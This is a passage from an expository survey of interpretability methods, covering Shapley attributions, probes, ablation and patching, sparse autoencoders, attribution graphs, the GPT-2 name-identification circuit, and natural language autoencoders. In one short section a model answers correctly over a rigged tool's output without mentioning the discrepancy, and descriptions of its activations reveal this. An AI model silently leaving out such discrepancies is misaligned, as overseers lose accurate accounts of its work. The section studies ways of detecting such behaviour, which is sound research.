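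Later processing can move the scores even further from the original definition. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets TokenShapley's negative scores to zero, then adds up the scores within each segment of a document. The totals are convenient for ranking segments, but they no longer satisfy efficiency.

### If exact scores were free

If exact Shapley values could be computed instantly for any prompt, there would be no sampling errors and no need for approximations such as ProxySPEX's trees. Users would still have to choose the players and the background, and each score would still be an average of differences in v. Exact scores already take almost no computation for the networks that add modulo 59, but they don't show which algorithm a network uses.

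Access to the weights also doesn't change what the scores describe. Verified SHAP uses every weight in the network to compute its bounds, but its scores are the same ones that enumeration would find from the outputs alone. Butler and colleagues make a similar distinction for interactions. They describe ProxySPEX as a way to answer "what combinations of inputs matter?" and leave the question of how the model computes its output from those inputs to mechanistic interpretability.

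## What can be learned by opening the network

Mechanistic interpretability relies on recording a network's activations and changing them partway through a forward pass. Its methods support claims of different strengths. Finding information in the activations is easier than showing that the output depends on it, and showing how several parts work together is harder still.

### Reading information from activations

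A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations, for example whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers run the network on many labeled inputs and record the activations at one layer. They train the probe on most of these activations and measure its accuracy on the rest, without changing the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports that this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019.

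High probe accuracy on new cases shows that the activations contain the information. Accuracy no better than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels would be evidence against this, but only for information in a form that this kind of probe can detect.

Most probes are linear, meaning they add up weighted activations and compare the sum with a threshold. A more powerful probe might compute the answer itself. Suppose a layer holds only two binary inputs, x1 and x2. A linear probe can't read XOR from them. The weighted sums at (1,0) and (0,1) have the same total as those at (0,0) and (1,1), so the first two can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it. A probe with a hidden layer could predict XOR perfectly, even though the network never compared the inputs.

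A linear probe can perfectly decode information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network copies x1 and x2 into two hidden units, then returns the first and multiplies the second by zero. A probe can read x2 perfectly, but x2 has no effect on the output. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) make the same point about probes in general in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. We have to change the information inside the network to find out whether the network uses it.

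### Changing an activation

Ablation removes a part's contribution and measures how much the output changes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the common ways to do this. Zero ablation sets the part's activation to zero, which is simple but arbitrary, since later parts may depend on its usual value. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over a set of reference inputs, which removes what varies across those inputs and keeps what they share. For example, if the reference sentences all call for a name but contain different names, mean ablation removes the information about which name to give but keeps the fact that a name should come next. Resample ablation uses the activation from one other input, which makes it a form of activation patching.

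Activation patching can separate the two parity networks that got identical Shapley values, one of which compares x1 with x2 and then the result with x3, while the other counts the ones. Suppose each network holds its intermediate result in a single activation. We run both on (1,1,1), but replace that activation with its value from a run on (1,1,0):

| | Compares in two steps | Counts the ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
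| Intermediate result at (1,1,1) | 0 | 3 |
| Intermediate result at (1,1,0) | 0 | 2 |
| Normal output at (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output at (1,1,1) after patching | 1 | 0 |

Patching changes the output of the second network but not the first, because the intermediate result depends on x3 only in the second. This result would refute the claim that the activation in the second network represents only x1 and x2.

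If ablating a part of the network changes the output, the output depends on that part. A lack of change is harder to interpret. When two parts do the same job and either is enough, ablating one changes nothing, just as hiding one input of a logical OR changed nothing at (1,1). To detect this, researchers can ablate both parts together. They can also run the network on an input that produces a different answer and restore one part's activation from the original run. This brings back the original answer if either part is enough, but not if the network needs both.

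### Splitting activity into internal features

Patching a unit tells us little about what the unit represents, because most units respond to several unrelated things. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units, which is called superposition. For example, two units can hold three concepts if each concept has its own pattern of activation: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit is active for all three, so it has no single meaning, but the pair of values identifies the concept. This works only if few concepts are active at once. When all three are equally active, their patterns add up to (0, 0), the same values as when no concept is active.

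A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover such patterns. It approximates the list of activations h at some point in the model as a sum

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where b is a fixed starting point, each d is a pattern learned in training, and each a is the strength of that pattern on the current input. There are usually many more patterns than units. Training reduces the error of the approximation while keeping most of the strengths at zero. The patterns are the internal features. Researchers label each one by reading passages of text on which it is strongly active.

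Researchers can test an internal feature's label on new text, and the label fails if the internal feature is often active where the label doesn't apply. To test whether the model uses the internal feature, they raise or lower its strength and let the forward pass continue. If the output doesn't change as the label suggests, they have no evidence that the internal feature plays the role they gave it.

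A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how one layer produces the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argue in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the MLP is the main obstacle to tracing this. Each internal feature typically combines a very large number of MLP units, and each unit applies its own fixed function to its total input, so tracing an effect through all of them produces a circuit too large to understand. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP. It predicts the MLP's output from its input, using a large set of units of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers can then work out from the transcoder's weights how strongly one internal feature drives another. A poor match between the transcoder's output and the MLP's would undermine those conclusions.

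### Tracing connections

A proposed circuit is a hypothesis about connections, for instance that part A affects part C through part B. Researchers test it by keeping the proposed parts and connections, ablating everything else, and comparing the remaining network's outputs with the original network's. They can also change A while holding B fixed. If C still changes, A must also affect it by another route.

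An attribution graph proposes connections for a single prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, whose units can contribute to the outputs of several MLP layers, with 30 million internal features. Putting it in place of the model's MLPs gave them a replacement model, which they used as follows:

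1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights. The replacement model uses these weights unchanged.
2. Add error nodes, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLPs. Researchers can't interpret these nodes, but their size shows how much the explanation leaves out.
3. Calculate how much each active internal feature contributes to each later one. With the attention weights and errors fixed, this is its activation times a fixed number. An activation of 2 and a connection of 0.3 would give a contribution of 0.6.
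4. Remove the nodes and connections that contribute little to the output, and group internal features with related meanings by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the corresponding activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would probably first recall that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. But the model might have memorized the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

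To see what Shapley values can tell us about this, consider a simplified game in which "Dallas" and "capital" are the players and the rest of the prompt is always present. Let v be 1 if the model answers "Austin" and 0 otherwise, and suppose it gives that answer only when both words are present. Here are two possible mechanisms:

| | Memorized pair | Two steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanism | "Dallas" and "capital" together give Austin | "Dallas" gives Texas; Texas and "capital" together give Austin |
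| v with neither word or only one | 0 | 0 |
| v with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Scores of "Dallas" and "capital" | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Interaction | 1 | 1 |
| Output after replacing Texas with California internally | Austin | Sacramento |

The first word added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each word scores 1/2 under both mechanisms. Changing the prompt may not distinguish the mechanisms either. If we replace "Dallas" with "Oakland", the two-step mechanism gives Sacramento, but so does the memorized pair mechanism if it has memorized Oakland too. The last row is different because it describes a change inside the model. The memorized pair doesn't use a representation of Texas, so replacing that representation can't affect the answer.

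In the attribution graph for the real model, Lindsey and colleagues found groups of internal features for Dallas, for Texas and for the word "capital". Another group promoted capitals in general as the output, and a fifth promoted "Austin". The Dallas group activated the Texas group, and the "capital" group activated the group for saying a capital. Both of the activated groups promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a path from Dallas to "Austin" that bypassed Texas. The model thus seemed to use both two-step reasoning and something more like memory.

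They then suppressed one group at a time in the original model by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group and the group for "Austin", but had little effect on the group for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the group for saying a capital and left the Texas group largely unchanged. When they suppressed the group for saying a capital, the model's completions were no longer capitals.

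To get a representation of another state for the swap, the researchers ran the model on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the internal features for California. Then they ran the original Dallas prompt again, suppressing the Texas group and activating the California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

This experiment shows that an internal representation of the state affects the model's answer, which no set of scores for the words in the prompt can show. If the model hadn't used the Texas features, the answer would have stayed "Austin". If the California features had merely promoted words connected with California, the answer could just as easily have been "Los Angeles". Instead, the model combined the new state with the request for a capital, as expected if it uses the two-step mechanism.

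The swap doesn't show that the whole answer normally goes through Texas, since the shortcut may contribute too. The internal effects are also weaker evidence than the change in the answer, because Lindsey and colleagues held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the model. They therefore gave the most weight to effects on the output. They chose the labels and groups before measuring any of these effects, so they could not adjust the labels or groups to fit the results. Swapping in places other than US states also worked in some cases, but took a stronger intervention.

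The result applies to one model. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced almost the same prompt through Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google. Their method, ACC++, looks for the signals that make an attention head attend to one token rather than another. In its trace, an MLP in layer 17 adds a signal at the end of the prompt that leads a head in the next layer to attend to geographic associations at "Dallas". That head then moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. Their description doesn't mention a separate Texas step, but Gemma may still have one, because ACC++ doesn't trace what causes an MLP to produce a signal. The trace does identify particular heads and MLPs, whereas Lindsey and colleagues' graph takes the attention weights as given.

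### Which name comes next

Before researchers had attribution graphs, they worked out circuits head by head. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The task, indirect object identification, is to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

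A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 heads carry out this procedure. In the example sentence, their roles are:

| Group | Heads | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
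| Induction | 4 | Record the same position with the help of the Previous Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the end of the prompt and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Movers are missing |

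They found the heads by working backward from the output using path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later part of the network, while path patching changes it only along chosen paths, such as those that lead directly to the logits. The replacement values came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none repeated.

Three heads had a large positive effect on the logit difference through the direct path. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy names, so they calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

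They then looked for what directs these heads to "Mary". An attention head compares a query, calculated at its own position, with a key at each earlier position, and attends most where the two match best. Four earlier heads, called the S-Inhibition heads, strongly affected the Name Movers' queries. Patching all four made the Name Movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

A score for the second "John" would not show whether the S-Inhibition heads pass on the name to avoid or its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues then patched in outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction heads from sentences with different position information. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads themselves. When they used sentences with different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% as large. These heads therefore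 mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, not which name it is.

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the whole circuit:

- Faithfulness: the circuit should do the task about as well as the model. With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 lower than the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.
- Completeness: the circuit and the model should remain similar when both lose the same heads. They did when the heads were random or formed one of the seven groups. But a search for the worst cases found sets of heads for which the two differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference.
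- Minimality: every head should matter in some situation. For each head, they found a set of other heads to remove such that removing the head as well changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

The backup heads made the completeness test necessary. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. A researcher who relied on that ablation alone might have concluded that the Name Movers were unimportant.

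Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name should lead to more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary between the two clauses raised the share of cases in which the model rated the wrong name as more likely from 0.7% to 23%. With a sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra length wasn't the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

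### How later work revised the circuit

This was an early result about a small model, and it covered only attention heads. Later work supports some of its details. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) rechecked the connections with a different method and again found that the S-Inhibition heads were the strongest input to the Name Movers' queries. They ranked only tenth among inputs to the Name Movers' keys, which also fits the original account.

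Miller and colleagues found that the 87% figure depends on how researchers ablate the model. Ablating individual connections outside the circuit, instead of whole heads, seems more appropriate for a circuit made up of connections, and it raises the typical score to well over 100%. Taking the replacement values from single sentences instead of averages lowers the score. The score also varies a lot between sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average but often not on individual sentences.

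Sentences that repeat both names raise a question about the procedure itself. With "Mary was happy" added in the middle, discarding every repeated name leaves nothing to output. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how the model and the circuit cope:

| Mentions of "Mary" | Logit difference, model | Logit difference, circuit |
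| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 |

A logit difference of 2.12 still means odds of about eight to one in favor of the right name, so the model must do more than the simple procedure. The circuit does even better than the model, but this is an artifact of the test, which ablates every connection outside the circuit, including those from the repeated "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition. Only the second "John" still reaches these heads, so the circuit suppresses "John" every time. In the full model, both repetitions reach them. When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new sentences, they found the same heads with additional connections.

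The original account also treated all the sentences as one task. Franco and colleagues traced each sentence separately and found that GPT-2 small handles the two orders of names differently. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden", several heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and one of the Name Movers uses that mark to find the name. When the right name comes first, the same Name Mover responds to more general signals about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe these signals, and they regard the descriptions as suggestive rather than conclusive.

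In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), Zhang, Geng and colleagues compared the circuit with the model on the sentences that the model gets wrong. These are less than 1% of the total, so they hardly affect an average. With mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but reproduced only 15% of its errors. It gave the right answer on the other 85%, so although it does the task better than the model, it is a worse account of how the model works.

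Zhang and colleagues searched for head outputs omitted from the original circuit that would reproduce the model's errors, and added 63 of them at particular positions. On 26,000 new sentences, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors. One cause of the errors was the object in the sentence. When they replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with information from the word "snack", 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors disappeared. More than half of these corrections depended on changes in the S-Inhibition heads. The original circuit did not account for the object, though the object sometimes determines which name the model gives.

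Other models may solve the task in other ways. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for the same types of head in three models, each with about a billion total or active parameters. In Pythia, ablating the heads that attend to the previous token reduced accuracy by 82 percentage points, while ablating the heads that looked like Name Movers raised it by 7. In OLMo, the heads that behaved like S-Inhibition heads mattered most. A head's attention pattern is not enough to establish its role, so researchers need to repeat the ablations in each model.

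Most of these revisions came from experiments that could have confirmed the original account. The connection between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers has held up, but the idea that GPT-2 small simply discards repeated names now looks like an approximation that works for most ordinary sentences.

### Translating activations into text

Labeling internal features and tracing circuits takes a lot of work, and researchers have recently tried to translate activations directly into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that uses two language models. The verbalizer receives the activations at a single token and writes a description. The reconstructor tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions.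 *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that ordinary English replaces the dictionary of patterns that a sparse autoencoder has to learn.

A description is useful to the reconstructor only if it contains information about the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured the quality of the reconstructions by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always predicting the average and 1 if it recovers the activations exactly. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8. To check whether the two models had developed a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

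Researchers can test whether a description captures something the model uses by editing the description. When given a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words such as "carrots", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They scaled the difference between the two results and added it to the model's activations at the line break. The edit succeeded about half the time, most often giving a line that ended in "mouse" or "house".

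Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the edit might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model had to give a random odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. This edit didn't name the new answer, so the description must have captured something about the reward that influences the model's choice.

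Descriptions can also suggest where to look with other methods. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Internal features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. Input scores could have shown that the tool's result had little effect on the answer, but not that the model had already computed one.

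Without such checks, a description is closer to a probe that doesn't need a question in advance. It may reveal information in the activations, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. The descriptions also contain false statements about the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes that recur over several tokens more than specific details.

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations can reveal information that the model doesn't report when asked. They used Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B and three kinds of text: blog posts by authors in three age groups, prose from three historical periods, and English essays by writers from nine native-language groups. They asked the model to identify the age group, period or native language, using 32 wordings of the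 question. They gave it either the text or descriptions of its activations at four to eight random places in the text. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate with the descriptions.

The information must have been recoverable from the activations, since the verbalizer receives nothing else from the text. But the verbalizer is a full language model, so it may have inferred a writer's native language from other information in the activations, just as a probe with a hidden layer can compute XOR. The advantage may also be limited to weaker models. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B, which leaves less room for descriptions to improve its accuracy.

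Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false statements. For a short period at the end of training, they had another language model reward claims it could confirm from the text and penalize claims it could disprove. Doing this throughout training had made the descriptions vague.

Bazzani and Mossing had less success improving the results of another test. Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to the correct option 30 times in a row, then to a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they checked whether the descriptions showed if the mark had misled it. To find out which answers the mark had influenced, they removed it from the prompt and ran the model again. Neither longer training nor their changes to the method improved the results much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under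 other circumstances.

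## Shapley values for neurons and attention heads

The Shapley values discussed so far divide an output among inputs, but the formula works for any set of players. The players could be neurons, attention heads or internal features, removed by ablation. The strongest objection to the argument from functionally equivalent networks is that perhaps Shapley values miss a network's mechanism only because people have chosen players outside the network.

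### The internal game

In an internal game, the players are parts of the network, such as neurons or attention heads, and the input stays complete. The value v(S) is the network's output, or its accuracy on a task, when the parts in S are intact and all the others are ablated. A part's Shapley value is the average change in v when we restore that part, taken over all orders of restoring the parts.

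Suppose a network receives an input t, which is 0 or 1, and copies it into two attention heads, A and B. One version of the network outputs the value of A and does not use B, while another outputs the average of A and B. Both versions always return t, so they are functionally equivalent and t has the same Shapley value in both.

Now let the heads be the players, with t = 1 and zero ablation. In the version that ignores B, restoring A always raises the output from 0 to 1 and restoring B does nothing, so the scores are 1 and 0. In the averaging version, restoring either head always adds 1/2, so the scores are 1/2 and 1/2. The head scores therefore differ between the two networks, even though any Shapley values for the inputs would be identical.

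The earlier argument doesn't apply here, because v now also depends on what the network does when some of its parts are missing, and two networks that give the same outputs when intact can give different outputs when parts are removed. Different scores therefore show that the networks differ internally, but networks that work differently can still get the same scores. For example, f subtracts 1 before its first unit and g subtracts 1 after it. If the players are the two units in each network's first layer, zero ablation gives f and g the same scores on every input.

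### Neuron Shapley

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image-recognition network. A filter is a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. The value v(S) was the network's accuracy with every filter outside S fixed at its average output. Since 2^17,216 coalitions are far too many to try, Ghorbani and Zou removed filters in random orders. They stopped following an order once accuracy had collapsed, and kept sampling only the filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain.

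Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

Ghorbani and Zou also used the scores to repair a smaller network that classified faces by gender and often misclassified Black women. This time v was accuracy on a set of photographs balanced by gender and race. They removed the filters with the most negative scores, which they could not have identified from scores for pixels. This raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9% without retraining.

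A filter's score still depends on what v measures. When v increased with an attacker's success in fooling Inception-v3 and decreased with accuracy on normal images, the ranking of filters had a correlation of only 0.3 with the ranking based on accuracy.

Ghorbani and Zou trained the face network again with dropout, which switches off random filters during training, and its filters' scores were more concentrated around zero. They suggest that dropout encourages redundancy, which would mean the scores reflect how the network is organized. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of organization, because the two networks also differed in function, with one 98% accurate and the other 95%.

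Internal scores can also show that the most active parts of a network are not always the ones that matter most. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to predict a chaotic signal and scored its units. One unit was barely active but contributed a great deal to the output because later operations transformed its activity. They calculated a separate score for each moment in time, since a single score would not show when a unit contributes.

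### Dividing up a single attention head

An attention head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values (which are not Shapley values) hold the information it moves. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) divided each head's effect among its queries, keys and values.

They ran the model on two prompts with different answers and let each of the three players take its activations from either prompt. This gives eight combinations per head, few enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. For each combination, v measured how strongly the head's output pointed toward the right answer and away from the wrong one. They got the direction for this comparison by running the two answer words through the model on their own.

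In GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", most of the Name Mover heads' effect came from their queries. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the S-Inhibition heads act mainly on those queries. But the query's large share of the effect doesn't show what the query contains. Wang and colleagues had to establish that with separate patching experiments.

Most of the S-Inhibition heads' effect came from their keys. This result is harder to interpret because the value function v measures only the direct contribution of a head's own output to the answer, and these heads affect the answer largely through the Name Mover heads. Saurez and colleagues also measured the shares only at the last token of the prompt.

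### Heads that matter in combination

Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX, their search for large interactions, to the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads. They took three layers each from the beginning, middle and end of the model and treated the 96 heads in each group as players. They defined v as the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They measured it for 5,000 random sets of heads per group, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

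In the deeper layers, interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in v. They also helped to predict which heads could be removed. Butler and colleagues chose which heads to keep using either ProxySPEX or LASSO, a regression that gives each head a single number. On the other 111 questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate at every level of pruning they tested. Butler and colleagues measured Fourier coefficients, not Shapley values. We could calculate Shapley values from the coefficients, but that would again leave only one number per head.

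Aghilar and colleagues, whose theorem was about pair scores for three-way parity, also studied ten heads from the GPT-2 circuit for choosing between names. Ten heads have only 1,024 coalitions, so they could use mean ablation to test every one. For v, they used the difference between the logits of the right and wrong names, averaged over 30 sentences. The experiment took about 21 minutes on an ordinary processor.

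For each head, they recorded how much v changed when they restored it while the other nine stayed ablated. They also recorded the smallest and largest changes over all combinations of the other nine. Here are the results for five heads, where 10.0 means head 0 in layer 10:

| Head | Role in the circuit | Change when restored alone | Smallest change | Largest change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
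| 9.9 | Name Mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.44 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |

Restoring head 10.0 alone makes the model slightly worse, but adding it after certain other heads have been restored improves the model by 0.78. These numbers show only that the head's benefit depends on other heads. The circuit suggests that this is because a Name Mover has little to steer it away from "John" without the S-Inhibition heads.

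These are the smallest and largest changes for each head. A head's Shapley value is an average of its changes, so it must lie between these two extremes. For head 9.6, the Shapley value could be anywhere from −1.21 to 0.19.

The results for pairs also fit the circuit. The Duplicate Token head and the Induction head both record where the first "John" was. Together, they never added more than the sum of their separate effects in any combination, and in at least one they added 0.23 less, as we would expect if one can partly replace the other. The Induction head and the S-Inhibition heads work in sequence, and these pairs added as much as 0.38 more than the sum, on average over the four pairs.

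When Aghilar and colleagues extended the game from 10 heads to 26, restoring one head alone meant leaving 25 others ablated instead of nine. Restoring head 9.6 alone then changed v by −0.30 instead of +0.15, and the figure for head 8.6 fell from 0.47 to 0.02. The score of an internal component therefore depends on which other components are players.

### Two interchangeable heads

*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) describes two identical representations that are both important to a prediction, although either alone would be enough. As with the two inputs of a logical OR, a method that removes one at a time gives both a score of zero. Shapley values have the advantage of giving both the same positive score.

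We can compare this case with two others by returning to the network that copies t into heads A and B. It could combine the copies in at least three ways and still always return t. With t = 1 and zero ablation, and with R again replacing negative numbers with zero, the results are:

| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed | The heads are averaged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | the smaller of 1 and A + B | R(A + B − 1) | (A + B)/2 |
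| v with neither head | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v with one head | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| v with both heads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fall in output when we remove one head | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Score of each head | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Interaction | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Each head gets half the credit in all three networks, so the scores alone don't show whether removing head A will do nothing, halve the output or eliminate it. The interaction distinguishes the three cases for the same reason that it distinguished XOR from the averaging model.

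Researchers can also test directly which parts are necessary and which are sufficient. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, did so in a 12-layer language model built like GPT-2 small, where a part was a single MLP unit or one channel of an attention head. Removing 13 parts changed a typical prediction, yet eight parts were enough to produce it when Oskin set all the others at that position to zero. A Shapley value averages a part's effect over both of these situations and many between them.

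### What replaces a removed part

Ablation needs a replacement value, just as removing an input does, and the choice can change the scores completely. Suppose t is 0 half the time, so that each head's average output is 1/2. We can recalculate the three networks' scores with other kinds of ablation. For resample ablation, we average the output over replacement runs with t = 0 and t = 1.

| Score of each head | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed | The heads are averaged |
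| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero ablation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mean ablation | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Resample ablation | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

With mean ablation, the interchangeable heads get no credit. Ablation sets each head to 1/2, and the two values add up to 1, so the output is correct even when both heads are ablated. No normal run would set the heads to 1/2, much as interventional removal can create combinations of inputs that never occur in the data.

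None of the three rows is the correct one. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, points out that zero and mean ablation measure different kinds of importance, because only zero ablation removes a head's average output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) mentions another option, replacing the activation with whatever constant harms the model's performance least.

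The choice of ablation method has also affected conclusions about real language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted from one group of inputs seemed to work slightly better on that group than on others. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it vanished, and in two models it reversed. Zero ablation also removed nearly all of the larger models' accuracy, so the comparison between resample and mean ablation is more informative.

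A similar problem may affect the interactions in Llama. Butler and colleagues set the removed heads to zero and scaled up the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate. If they removed half of a layer's heads, for example, they doubled the contribution of the rest. Removing one head thus changed the effect of all the others in its layer, which could have produced some of the interactions within layers. The scaling alone would not explain why these interactions grew with depth.

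### What a part represents and does

Shapley scores helped Ghorbani and Zou decide which filters to examine, but did not show what those filters responded to. To find out, they looked at the images that activated each filter most and generated new images to activate it strongly. One filter critical for recognizing zebras responded to diagonal stripes. Another, critical for recognizing dumbbells, seemed to respond to people with visible arms, probably because such people often appear in pictures of dumbbells.

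Nor does a part need to have only one role. Consider again the two units that hold three concepts in superposition, with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose a later layer detects a concept by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in the concept's pattern and adding the results. If v is this sum for whichever concept is active, zero ablation gives the following scores:

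| Active concept | Score of first unit | Score of second unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On average the units look equally important, even though the second contributes nothing to the first concept and accounts for most of the other two. Scoring each concept separately reveals this difference, but it requires already knowing which concepts to separate.

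*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* warns against naming parts after the tasks they affect. Its experiment removed single transistors from a computer chip and checked which video games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they carry out simple operations, such as those needed for addition, that are not specific to any game. Calling one a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore be a mistake. The removals correctly identified which transistors a game needed but did not explain what they did.

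Internal features are more promising players than units because researchers have usually labeled them. *MinShap* (2026) describes such a game for a sparse autoencoder, where v(S) is the output after setting all internal features outside S to zero and rebuilding the activations from the rest. A high score for an internal feature labeled "Texas" would be much more informative than a high score for head 9.6, but the label can be wrong regardless of the score. The scores also divide up the output computed from the rebuilt activations, and that output may differ from the model's own.

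Even correct labels and exact scores would not show how the parts work together. In a simplified version of the prompt about Dallas, the players are the groups of internal features for Dallas and Texas, and v is 1 if the model answers "Austin". In one possible mechanism, the Dallas group activates the Texas group, which leads to the answer. In another, the two groups act separately on a later part that needs both. Under both mechanisms, v is 1 when both groups are intact and 0 otherwise, so each group scores 1/2 and their interaction is 1.

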